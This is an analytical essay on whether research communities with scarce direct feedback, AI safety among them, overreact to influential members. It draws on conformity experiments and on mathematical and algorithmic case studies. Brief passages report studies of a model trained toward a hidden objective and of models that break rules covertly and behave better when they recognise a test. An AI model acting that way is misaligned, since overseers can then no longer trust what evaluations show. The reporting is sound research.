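# Social influence and overreaction in research communities where direct feedback is scarce

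## The argument and the terms it uses

Researchers read what colleagues think, notice whose papers get cited and whose projects get funded, and adjust their own beliefs and plans. Psychologists have run experiments on this kind of social influence since at least the 1930s. In most sciences, results also shape what researchers believe. When an experiment fails, a popular idea loses support no matter who favoured it. Where results come slowly or never, colleagues' opinions have more influence. Some people worry that communities in this position stop thinking independently and shift too far toward the views of their most prominent members. They have raised this worry about AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

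A chemist who tests battery coatings can see every week whether the new cells hold their charge longer, and can mostly rely on those results in deciding what to believe. If the head of the laboratory thinks a coating is hopeless but the cells keep improving, the head will have to give way. An engineer who designs seals for an underground store of nuclear waste might have to wait forty years for the first measurement that could expose a bad design, because the seals must last for centuries. Until then she has theory, computer models and small accelerated tests, all of which rest on assumptions that nobody can check yet, and the opinions of other engineers. If the most respected of them switches to a different design, she has to decide how far to change her own view, with no measurement the following week to show whether she changed it too much.

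The argument about fields like hers has five premises:

1. Some research fields get little *direct feedback*, meaning information from the world, not from colleagues, about whether a claim or method is right.
2. People who lack direct feedback rely more on *peer cues*: any sign of what colleagues believe or value, such as a stated view, a citation count, a grant or a hire.
3. This reliance crowds out independent judgement.
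4. The group then overreacts to its influential members.
5. AI safety is such a field.

The conclusion is that AI safety should measure the overreaction and correct it.

Each premise can hold while the next one fails. A field can go without feedback for decades while its members ignore each other and pursue their own theories. People can rely on peer cues and still collect their own evidence, in which case the cues add to what they know. Independent judgement can shrink without any overreaction to leaders, because people who imitate each other may not change course even when an influential member presents good evidence. The whole pattern could also be real in other fields while AI safety gets enough feedback to avoid it. Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that the correction does less harm than the error. That might be false if the correction persuades a young field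 to stop listening to its most knowledgeable members.

### What people learn from the world and from each other

A *long-horizon field* is one whose central claims people can check only after many years, or only once. The second case includes much of social science. In *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems*, the complexity researcher Dirk Helbing (2010) notes that people who model societies often have "just one realization (one human history)" rather than a set of equivalent systems to compare, and that their data often do not show which of several models is right. He adds that, as a side effect, rival schools often do not talk to each other and probably reject each other's project proposals more often. Feedback is still a matter of degree, since a field can have plenty of it on small questions and none on the large one that drew people in.

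*Deference* means adopting another person's view, or moving towards it, because that person holds it. A traveller who takes a local's advice on where to find good coffee defers, which is sensible because on most questions somebody else is better placed to judge. An engineer who changes her mind after checking a colleague's calculation has not deferred, because her reason for changing it is the calculation itself. An employee who builds to the boss's plan while privately doubting it has not deferred either, because he has not adopted the boss's view.

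Anyone who defers has two opinions to keep track of. Her *independent impression* is what she would believe from her own evidence and reasoning, leaving out others' conclusions. Her *all-things-considered view* is what she believes after taking those conclusions into account as well. Say the engineer's own analysis gives a seal a 10% chance of failing, a respected colleague says 40%, and she settles on 25%. Her *weight of advice*, which is how far she moves towards the colleague's estimate as a fraction of the gap between them, is then

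(25 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 0.5.

She can reasonably have both numbers. But if she reports the 25% and her listeners think it came only from her own analysis, they will count the colleague's 40% a second time, because the 25% is partly based on it.

Suppose she has also seen a hairline crack in a test sample that nobody else has looked at. That is a *private signal*, evidence that one person has and others can learn of only from what that person says or does. *Crowding out* happens when the availability of peer cues reduces the independent evidence that people gather, use or report. She might never run the test because the experts already agree, run it and disregard the crack, or take the crack seriously but keep quiet. The best-known model of such a loss is the *information cascade*, a sequence of choices in which each person rationally ignores their own signal and copies those before them.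 A person's *influence weight* is the share of the group's final opinion that traces back to that person's starting opinion.

### Two reasons to go along

People may agree with colleagues because the colleagues might know something or because they might reward agreement. Psychologists call the first *informational influence* and the second *normative influence*. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) defines informational influence as influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", and normative influence as influence to conform with another's expectations. OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* gives everyday examples of both. Passengers follow a crowd to the baggage carousel because the crowd probably knows the way, and people buy shoes they cannot afford because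 they want a group to accept them. Informational influence normally changes what people privately believe, while normative influence may change only what they say in public.

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two kinds of influence with a task borrowed from the psychologist Solomon Asch. Subjects matched a line to one of three others, which is easy, but only after hearing the answers of several accomplices of the experimenters. On 12 of 18 trials, the accomplices all gave the same, plainly wrong answer. Subjects went through two such series, so each could make up to 24 errors by following the accomplices. Subjects who sat face to face with them made 7.08 such errors on average. Others, who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, supposedly anonymously, averaged 5.92. In another condition, the experimenters kept the partitions but told subjects that they belonged to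 a group and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. The average rose to 12.47.

The prize rewarded accuracy and gave nobody a better view of the lines, so most of the extra errors probably came from normative influence. Seven of the fifteen subjects in that version spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the group, while nobody in the version without a group did. The errors that subjects still made behind the partitions are harder to interpret. Deutsch and Gerard attributed them to informational influence, but they also reported that many subjects had not understood that their answers were anonymous.

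Independent impressions were easy to protect, at least when subjects were judging lines on a card. When subjects behind the partitions first wrote down their own answer on a sheet that they would sign and hand in, errors fell from 5.92 to 1.38. Errors fell less, to 3.90, when subjects wrote their answer on a pad and wiped it clean after each trial, so that no one else would see it.

### Overreaction and its neighbours

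*Overreaction* means changing a belief or plan by more than the new information warrants. Suppose the engineer gives a rival design a 20% chance of being the better one, then hears that the field's leading figure has adopted it. If the leading figure was twice as likely to adopt the design if it is better than if it is not, her odds should double from 1:4 to 2:4, which is a probability of 33%. If she jumps to 60%, she has multiplied her odds by six when the news warranted only doubling them. But if the leading figure was six times as likely to adopt the design if it is better, 60% is correct. A large change of mind therefore does not prove overreaction, and much of the difficulty in testing the argument lies in determining how strong the evidence was.

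People often use three other words for this complaint, but each means something different. The encyclopedia entry *Compliance and Conformity* defines *conformity* as a change in behaviour or belief towards a group standard as a result of the group's influence. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects conformed when they picked the wrong line. The definition doesn't require the change to be too large, and someone who moves towards a well-informed group may move just as far as she should.

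*Herding* is copying other people's actions. For example, the economist Robin Hanson remarks in *The Two Big Games* that most people with wealth to invest copy other investors and make no independent judgement. These investors need not know each other or care what the others think of them.

*Groupthink* is the failure of a close-knit group to air objections and information that its own members could supply. Fortune (2015) reports that private investment clubs tend to lose money when their members have close social ties. The best-performing clubs have norms that favour sharing new information even if it contradicts the consensus. Groupthink can therefore lead to underreaction, for example when a club dismisses a bad earnings report.

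Agreement by itself does not show that anything has gone wrong. Asch thought that social life depended on consensus. In a 1955 passage reprinted in a Macmillan psychology textbook, his only requirement for a productive consensus was "that each individual contribute independently out of his experience and insight".

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that people rely on peers when they lack direct feedback dates back to at least 1954, when the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. They try objective means first, and if they find none, they compare themselves with other people. For example, someone who believes that a surface is unbreakable can hit it with a hammer, but someone who believes that a seal will last five hundred years has no such test. According to the encyclopedia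 entry *Social Comparison Processes*, the drive grows with the importance of the opinion, its relevance to what the person is about to do, the group's relevance to the opinion, and the person's attraction to the group. The same factors strengthen the pressure towards uniformity. A small field whose members think their subject momentous and like each other's company fits that description rather well. Because the theory is about how individuals evaluate themselves, it supports the second premise, but the fourth needs other evidence.

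Deutsch and Gerard hypothesised that a person who sees that others find a question as hard as she does will trust their judgement no more than her own, unless something raises her confidence in it, such as agreement among three uncertain judges. Normative influence does not depend on such trust, and the less sure she is of her own view, the less she resists the wish to fit in. Deutsch and Gerard had no data on the hypothesis about trust. In a long-horizon field, everybody knows that nobody can check the answers. If the hypothesis is right, peer cues should persuade the field's members less than they would elsewhere, while social pressure meets less resistance.

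Hanson's essay describes how that pressure works through careers. In what Hanson calls the consensus game, people want to be seen as having favoured whichever side wins the meeting. In the outcome game, they want to have favoured the decision that works out best in the long run. A consensus player gathers allies beforehand, or waits until the decision leans one way and then supports it. An outcome player studies the fundamentals, puts a clear recommendation in writing and, if possible, bets on it. Hanson thinks that most academic rewards come through consensus games, since jobs, grants and publications depend on what prestigious people think of the work now, while long-term citations count for little. The essay gives no data for this, but the outcome game plainly can't be judged until the outcome is known, which in a long-horizon field is decades after hiring committees meet.

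A member of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, made a similar complaint in 2020. She or he objected to the movement's preference for "value-aligned" colleagues, people who share its values and general outlook. Such colleagues save time because nobody has to argue over basics. But they are also likely to share blind spots, and a movement whose goal is so uncertain needs people who will notice its mistakes. On this account, leaders fund and hire people who think like them, members see deference to those leaders as humility, and a member puzzled by a leader's decision hesitates to object because objecting might only show that she has not understood it. Here conformity comes before the loss of feedback, the reverse of the order in the five premises. The feedback lost is also mostly criticism from other people rather than direct feedback.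 Both processes could happen at once and reinforce each other.

The critic admitted that the evidence for this was thin. Much of it was personal experience, and one reader replied that the supposed signs of hero worship were ordinary good manners. The most solid data came from surveys between 2014 and 2019, in which 64% to 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, compared with 23% of philosophers. That gap could be explained by groupthink, by consequentialism being true, or by a movement devoted to good consequences attracting consequentialists.

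A writer on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority, drew the link between scarce feedback and groupthink most directly, in a few informal lines. The writer conjectured that longtermists are "plausibly" more prone to groupthink than people who work on nearer problems, because it is hard to tell how present work will affect the far future, so people will judge their work by feedback from others. A reply said that longtermists had had some protection from groupthink because only fairly strange people had chosen to spend their lives on such questions, but that this protection was disappearing.

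## How scarce direct feedback is in AI safety and other long-horizon research

The conjecture about longtermists assumes that they get little direct feedback. A field can lack feedback in several ways, and may have a serious problem with one but not another. For the engineer with the nuclear waste store, the main problem is *delay*. She will get a clear answer about whether her seal works, but not for forty years. A doctor who treats back pain hears from patients within weeks, but many of them would have recovered anyway. Because of this *noise*, she may need hundreds of patients to learn what the treatment did.

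The engineer can get a faster answer by baking a small seal in an oven for a month. The result is precise, but it only shows how the seal holds up during a month of heat, and she needs to know how it will hold up over several centuries at lower temperatures. So feedback also varies in its *closeness to the real goal*, and researchers often accept less closeness to get results sooner. Feedback varies, too, in how many people can *interpret* it. If only twenty specialists can interpret the oven data, everyone else has to rely on what the specialists say, which is a peer cue rather than direct feedback.

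### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for recognising typhoid fever very early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and he was invariably right because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses this story to explain a distinction that the psychologist Robin Hogarth drew in 2001. Feedback in a *kind* learning environment is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes to the right actions or judgements, while in a *wicked* one it is poor, misleading or missing. The physician had plenty of feedback with little noise, but it was misleading, so more of it would only have made him more confident.

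Hogarth and colleagues classify learning environments as kind or wicked by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they apply what they learned. Their example is a personnel manager who uses test scores to predict how well applicants will do a job. Her environment is kind if past and present applicants differ only by random variation. It is wicked if she has only seen the work of people who scored above 10, because she hired nobody else, or if the pool of applicants has changed without her noticing. It is also wicked if the high scorers did well because the firm gave them excellent mentors. A larger sample might not fix these systematic mismatches. People often assume that the two settings match, and even someone who knows that observations are missing has no clear rule for correcting for them.

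Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a compatible view from opposite starting points. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single option and needed no other. Researchers in his tradition had also studied nurses who could spot dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting bad intuitions, starting with his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had negligible value, but his feeling of certainty persisted.

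The two men agreed that an intuition deserves trust when the environment is predictable enough and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. The person's confidence is not a reliable sign that the intuition is sound. A predictable environment can still involve a lot of luck. The online chapter *Expertise* groups poker with chess, for example. It places the stock market at the other end of the range, because share prices should already reflect any public clues.

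Kahneman and Klein also write that researchers in Klein's tradition choose which experts to study mostly by asking the experts' peers. Kahneman and Klein accept this method if the peers agree and there is evidence that their agreement tracks objective aspects of performance. Firefighters can say that a fire would not have spread so far if a particular colleague had been in charge, and they have seen enough fires to judge this. People who study how to control AI systems much more capable than humans can also agree about who has the best judgement, but they have not yet seen anyone try to control such a system, so they can't check their agreement against performance at that task.

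### Which questions in AI safety get answers

AI safety includes questions of nearly every kind. The ratings in this table are rough, and a specialist might well rate some of them one step higher or lower.

| Question | Delay | Noise | Closeness to the real goal | Who can read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a method find a flaw that experimenters planted in a model? | Days | Low | Uncertain, because real flaws may differ | Anyone who knows what the experimenters planted |
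| Does a safeguard stop known attacks on a current model? | Days to weeks | Low to moderate | High for those attacks, low for new ones | Many specialists |
| Does a model misbehave in everyday use? | Months | High, because serious cases are rare | High for current models | Mostly the developer, who holds the records |
| Will a method hold for systems much more capable than people? | Years, with perhaps one trial | Unknown | This is the goal | Nobody yet |
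| Does a law or a pause lower the risk of catastrophe? | Years to decades | Very high, with only one history to observe | High | Experts, who may never agree |

AI safety researchers get feedback fastest when they plant a flaw in a model and test whether others can find it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. Because the experimenters had chosen the objective, they could check the answers immediately, and the results didn't depend on any senior colleague's opinion.

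It is much harder to say what such a success implies about systems far more capable than people. The personnel manager knew nothing about applicants who scored below 10, and Hogarth and colleagues put any prediction beyond the range of past data in the same category. A method that works on today's models has been tested only on those models. People thought of the flaws in these exercises and knew how to install them, but a flaw that arises by itself in training may look quite different. Examiners would also have no answer key for a system whose work they could not follow.

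A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained models not to break rules covertly. Covert rule-breaking in tests fell sharply, but the trained models also recognised tests more often, and that recognition by itself made them behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore not carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

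Extrapolation can sometimes work. Hogarth and colleagues note that a changing environment can still be kind if people can infer the pattern of change from past observations, as they can with the seasons. If a safety method works a little better or worse with each generation of models, researchers can extend the trend and test their prediction on the next generation. The waste engineer has no such series of results. The trend could still break when people can no longer judge the models' work, which is when researchers most need it to hold. Much of the disagreement about whether AI safety lacks feedback is about how likely that break is.

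The fifth premise, that AI safety is a field with little feedback, therefore seems about half right. Researchers get fast feedback on much of their daily work, so a famous researcher's mistake about that work shouldn't last long. But they get hardly any feedback on the question that makes the field seem urgent, or on which of their daily projects will turn out to matter for that question.

### Argument as a kind of feedback

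Some people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would say even this is too gloomy. In one online discussion, a participant wrote that the field had no concrete feedback about which strategies would align systems at least as intelligent as people. Another replied that there was plenty of it, because people who think hard about an idea can tell whether it makes sense. The second participant compared alignment to higher mathematics, where researchers also proceed by verbal argument. Only a small group can follow the argument, this participant said, but its members can see a mistake as plainly as an engineer sees a cracked seal.

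The same person admitted that the small group may be surrounded by many more people who have opinions and use similar language, and that these people may reach an unsupported consensus. Outsiders can't tell this consensus from agreement among the experts. Outsiders include funders, students and, on any specialised question, most of the field. They can observe only who accepts an argument, so the argument itself doesn't give them direct feedback. A participant in a related discussion added that if research is hard to verify, only the leading thinkers can hope to check anybody's claims.

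Mathematicians have a milder form of this problem. In *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow wrote that mathematics has no replication crisis but does have long, specialised proofs and few qualified referees willing to check them carefully. In 2026 computers took over some of that checking using Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs precisely enough for a machine to check every step. Two results from that October concern beliefs that mathematicians and computer scientists had held for decades without such a check.

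### A proof that mathematicians had taken on trust

Mathematicians have classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, into eighteen infinite families and 26 exceptions. The proof that this list is complete runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, so almost everyone who used the theorem had to trust other people's reading of it. *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, treats the roles of trust and consensus as part of the theorem's history.

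The experts were not complacent about it. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) described a group of mathematicians who were partway through rewriting the entire proof. In the same year, Scientific American reported on four specialists' condensed, 350-page guide to the proof.

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to put the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. They found many errors in the published articles, most of them minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and conditions an author forgot to state. They also had to resolve 34 more serious discrepancies. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The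 Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves the theorem a different way.

The experts had been right about the theorem, even though one of its main supports did not hold as published. This may be partly because people who use a false theorem tend to run into contradictions, which gives mathematicians feedback beyond reading the proof. Either way, a small group of specialists had kept a very long argument sound enough to pass a check of every step. That is good evidence that argument can serve as feedback, at least when the argument is a proof.

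### An assumption that computer scientists had built on

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, so a list twice as long takes four times as long. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and takes about *n*³ steps. After decades in which nobody found a method with a smaller exponent for either problem, theorists adopted the hypotheses that no such method exists. They then proved *reductions*, which show how a much faster method for some other problem would yield a much faster method for 3SUM or APSP. If the hypotheses are true, those other problems must be hard too.

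Theorists generally believed the hypotheses, though some of them openly called the evidence weak. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published a note, written about two years earlier, that described both hypotheses as widely believed. His reasons were that many people had looked for faster methods and failed, which he called "not mathematical evidence", and that he thought none existed. In 2014, Grønlund and Pettie had described the evidence for 3SUM as "rather thin" in *Threesomes, Degenerates, and Love Triangles*. They had also just beaten *n*² by a factor that grows slowly with the logarithm of *n*. This refuted the strictest form of the hypothesis, but theorists kept the looser form, which allowed such savings but no smaller exponent.

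In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted that form too, along with the APSP hypothesis. Anthropic's model Claude had discovered the algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the 3SUM exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead. This refuted the 3SUM hypothesis because the hypothesis ruled out any exponent below 2, but the looser belief that 3SUM takes *about* *n*² steps was hardly wrong. By mid-November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a different algorithm for 3SUM and refuted a related hypothesis about sums of *k* numbers for every odd *k*.

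One algorithm refuted both hypotheses because theorists had reduced both problems to a third, which is to decide, for every link in a sparse network, whether it forms part of a triangle. This third problem had to be hard if either 3SUM or APSP was, so many theorists had come to regard it as "one of the most reliably hard problems" in their area, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams recall. Once someone found a faster way to solve it, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and many other problems.

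Some theorists had made an assumption that seemed safer, that only one of three hypotheses needed to be true: 3SUM, APSP or the strong exponential time hypothesis, which says roughly that no method for solving large logical puzzles does much better than trying every combination. Specialists in three areas had failed to find faster algorithms, and it seemed unlikely that they had all missed something. By the end of the same month, all three hypotheses had been refuted. An OpenAI proof refuted the third, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Either the specialists' failures were less independent than they seemed, or each failure was weaker evidence than people had thought.

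### What the two cases can show

Two cases are too few to estimate how often expert agreement fails. Hardness hypotheses are also a biased sample. Fortnow noted on Computational Complexity (2018) that a single algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy, while showing that it is hard means ruling out infinitely many. False hypotheses are therefore more likely to be settled than true ones. This bias may partly explain why Gasarch scored himself one out of four on his favourite hardness assumptions that autumn.

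The failure of the 3SUM hypothesis doesn't show that theorists deferred to each other, either, because people can work independently and all fail. Theorists also disagreed in public about the bigger conjectures. Ryan Williams gave a 20% chance that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow thought this estimate was nearly 20 points too high.

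The researchers who published the refutation had previously tried similar approaches without success. One of them has since written that she was convinced for years that some closely related conjectures were false, and told many of her students so. A student wrote up their attempts in March 2023, but the notes went unused until she gave them to two publicly available AI models, together with the old paper that held the missing ingredient. Each model refuted those conjectures in less than half an hour. Without the notes, both models failed in three attempts. By her account, people in the field already had doubts about the conjectures and the idea needed to refute them, but nobody pushed hard enough. If people gave up early because everyone thought 3SUM was hard, that would be crowding out, but we can't tell from her account whether they did.

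For AI safety, it is more useful to compare the evidence behind the two beliefs. Specialists in group theory had a written proof they could check line by line, while theorists working on 3SUM had a long record of failed attempts. A good deal of what people believe in AI safety also rests on failed attempts to break a safeguard or solve a problem. Other beliefs in the field rest on chains of reasoning, but these usually start from assumptions about systems that do not exist yet. A reader can find every step valid and still not know whether the assumptions are true. The record of the classification therefore gives the mathematical analogy only limited support, although it shows that a field can stay close to the truth for decades without experiments.

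In mathematics, a funder who cannot follow a proof no longer has to rely entirely on the reputation of those who say they can, because a computer can sometimes certify the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes proofs that a computer had certified when almost no human yet understood them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains how a reader can get an important signal from such a certificate, after running some tests if an AI system wrote the code. Alignment researchers have no equivalent way to check arguments about how future systems will behave.

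## Whether people rely more on peers when they cannot check for themselves

Psychologists can test whether people rely more on peers when they cannot check a claim themselves by using small laboratory tasks, where they control what people see and what they find out afterwards. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on a whole profession, such as giving half of the world's waste engineers a way to test seals within a week and comparing how much each half listens to its peers. In the laboratory, psychologists can make a claim hard to check either by weakening the evidence people have when they judge, for instance by showing a photograph for only half a second, or by withholding the result afterwards. The premise that people without direct feedback rely more on peer cues is about missing results, but most of the experiments that seem to support it weakened the evidence instead, which has different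 effects from withholding results.

### A light in a dark room and lines on a card

In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif sat people in a dark room, showed them a point of light and asked how far it moved. He did not tell them that the light was fixed and only seemed to drift because the eye had nothing to compare it with. People who judged alone each settled into a range of their own. When Sherif put them in groups of two or three and had them call out their estimates, their ranges converged. People who had started in a group mostly kept to its range when they later judged alone.

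Macmillan's psychology textbook treats this as informational influence, meaning that the subjects used each other's estimates as evidence of how far the light moved. It reports similar findings for judgements of touch, number and taste. Sherif's experiment shows that people use peer cues when they have little other information. But it had no comparison group that learned the truth after each guess, so it can't show whether feedback would have reduced their use of those cues.

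Solomon Asch's line task, which Deutsch and Gerard later borrowed, tests nearly the opposite case, because subjects can check the answer by looking at the card. In Asch's own version, with six to eight accomplices, 123 subjects repeated the wrong answer on 36.8% of the trials where the accomplices gave one. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that most answers on those trials were independent and that a notable minority of subjects never went along, although people often cite the result as proof that independent judgement is fragile.

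The result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, using five accomplices and ten sets of lines. The accomplices gave the right answer on four sets, and almost no subject erred on those. On the other six, subjects gave the accomplices' wrong answer 33% of the time on average, ranging from 10% on one set to 47% on another.

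Franzen and Mader then asked the same people five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, again after most of the accomplices had answered. When the accomplices said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects said so too, compared with 29% when the accomplices said the opposite. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points.

That figure can be roughly compared with the 33%. Suppose that some people repeat whatever the group says and the rest answer for themselves. The gap between the two versions of a political question then equals the share who repeat the group's answer. The error rate on the lines measures roughly the same thing, since hardly anyone gets those wrong without the group's influence. By this rough estimate, 38% went along with the group on questions that have no correct answer, and 33% did so on questions they could settle by looking.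 If being unable to check made people much more dependent on others, the difference would probably be bigger.

Political opinions are an odd test of this, though, because a person can know what she favours without checking anything, and she may say something else to avoid an argument with five strangers. To learn whether uncertainty itself increases reliance on others, an experimenter has to vary the question's difficulty and keep everything else the same.

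### Weaker evidence

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, tested this with an eyewitness task. Subjects saw a photograph of a man, then a line-up of four, and had to pick him out after two accomplices had both named the same wrong man. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Task* (2016), the easy version showed the photograph for five seconds and the line-up for ten, and the hard version showed them for half a second and one second. Baron and colleagues also varied how much the answer mattered by telling some subjects that the task measured eyewitness ability and that the most accurate would receive $20, and telling others that it was only a pilot study.

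In the easy version, subjects who were not offered a prize conformed about as often as Asch's subjects did, and the prize cut that rate by about half, to 15%. In the hard version, the prize made people conform more. This makes sense if they were using the accomplices as a source of information. Someone who badly wants to be right will trust her own eyes if she got a good look at the man, but will rely more on other people's answers if she caught only a glimpse.

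The first study had only 90 subjects across four conditions, but Baron and colleagues found the same increase on hard tasks in a second study. Franzen and Mader describe a larger online experiment with a similar result, in which Bhanot and Williamson asked 391 people 60 trivia questions and displayed the most popular answer to each. People chose the popular answer more often when they were paid for correct answers.

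Franzen and Mader paid half of their subjects one franc for each line they judged correctly. Conformity was 25% among the paid subjects and 33% among the rest. This result seems consistent with the studies in which payment increased conformity, although Franzen and Mader think it casts doubt on them. People who judge lines can nearly always see the answer, and Baron and colleagues also found that payment reduced conformity on easy tasks.

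A researcher in a long-horizon field who cares a great deal about being right is probably more like the subjects who saw the photograph for half a second. If so, caring about being right will make her listen to colleagues more. This gives some support to the idea that people rely more on peers when they cannot check for themselves. However, the accomplices in these experiments were always wrong, while in a real field people who seem to know more than others often do.

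The best-known experiments on difficulty and advice are now hard to use. Francesca Gino and Don Moore (2007) had people make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then revise them after seeing someone else's. According to the abstract, as reproduced in the blog post *Is there a reason why we sometimes follow advice and sometimes ignore it?*, people gave advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones, whether they had to seek it out or got it automatically.

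But Moore believes that Gino collected, entered and analysed the data for *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, and he has never had the raw files. His statement, last updated in November 2024, is on the paper's page at Many Co-Authors, where Gino's co-authors record who handled the data. A replication failed to confirm the results, and he is unsure what to think about the paper's claims. The paper deserves little weight until someone replicates it successfully. The simpler finding that people give advice more weight on harder questions does not depend on this paper, since other experimenters have found it in preregistered studies with far more subjects.

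### Missing results

These experimenters changed how well people could see the answer or how much they cared about it, but none compared people who learned whether they had been right with people who did not. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, made that comparison with 46 people. On each trial, two boxes of dots flashed for about a sixth of a second, and the subject said which box held more dots and how sure she was. She then heard one of four recorded advisers and could change her answer. Half of the subjects heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback.

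Pescetelli and Yeung found that advice moved the two groups by about the same amount, with no reliable effect of feedback. This is the most direct test of the premise among these experiments, and the result does not support it. But with 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Everyone, including the group without feedback, also saw their own percentage of correct answers at the end of each block, which is more feedback than the waste engineer gets.

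More surprisingly, people without feedback still gave more weight to the better advisers. Two of the advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time, and the subjects somehow noticed. Pescetelli and Yeung think they did it by tracking agreement. If a subject picks the correct box with probability *a*, an adviser picks it with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they will agree with probability

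*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

A subject who is right 70% of the time will therefore agree with the better advisers on 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%. She can learn from this small gap over hundreds of trials, especially if she pays most attention to disagreements on trials where she felt sure.

The method works less well when the subject is less accurate. If she is only guessing, so that *a* is 50%, she will agree with every adviser half the time, however good or bad they are. The method fails more seriously when errors are not independent. If she is right 70% of the time, an adviser who makes exactly her mistakes is also right 70% of the time but always agrees with her, and so will look better to her than one who is right 80% of the time.

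Jaquiery's *Advice-taking in the Dates task* tested whether people fall into this trap. Participants guessed the year of historical events and received advice from two advisers, one at a time. One adviser's suggestions clustered around the correct year. The other's clustered around whatever the participant had just guessed, so they were useless. On some trials both advisers gave the same sort of advice, neither correct nor close to the participant's guess, and Jaquiery used these trials to compare the weight people gave each of them:

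| | Weight of advice from the accurate adviser | Weight of advice from the agreeing adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with feedback | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Participants without feedback | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Overall, people without feedback gave advice a weight of 0.62, against 0.48 for people with it. The premise predicts a difference in this direction, but the analysis covered only 29 people and the difference could easily be chance. The result for the two advisers is much clearer. People who got feedback learned to discount the adviser who echoed them, while people who got none trusted both about equally. Nearly all of the extra weight that the group without feedback gave to advice went to the adviser who echoed them.

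Jaquiery reports that Pescetelli and Yeung's later experiments with dots showed a similar pattern. Agreeing advisers had more influence regardless of feedback, but the effect was much stronger without it. So a lack of feedback may change whom people listen to more than how much they listen. That would make it harder to notice the shared blind spots that worried the critic of effective altruism. However, the agreeing adviser formed its opinions by copying the participant's, which real colleagues rarely do, and Jaquiery notes that people might have ignored it had they known how it worked.

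How much people rely on others also depends on how much feedback they have had in the past. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a task, then took feedback away and offered advice. Everyone took more advice from advisers with more experience than they had, and how much they took depended on the size of the gap. This is sensible when experience has taught the adviser something. In a field where nobody has had feedback on the main question, newcomers may still take more advice from senior colleagues, even though the extra years have not taught those colleagues the answer.

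### Connections in grants and journals

If the premise also holds outside the laboratory, peers' views and personal ties should count for more in fields where results settle few questions. In *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, Pfeffer (1993) reviewed research on a closely related question. Sociologists of science call a field *paradigmatically developed* when its members agree on which questions, methods and training will advance it. Lodahl and Gordon measured this in the early 1970s by asking academics in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science to rank seven fields by their level of consensus. Later researchers used indirect signs, such as the length of dissertation abstracts, reasoning that people who share a vocabulary need fewer words. Their scale, built from such signs, correlated above 0.8 with the survey results.

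Pfeffer, Salancik and Leblebici (1976) used the idea to study grants from the US National Science Foundation. Among departments of the same size and quality, those with a colleague on the advisory board tended to receive a larger share of the money, and this relationship was stronger in less developed fields. Pfeffer, Leong and Strehl (1977) found that institutions with members on journals' editorial boards published more in those journals, after controls for size and quality. This relationship was also stronger in less developed fields.

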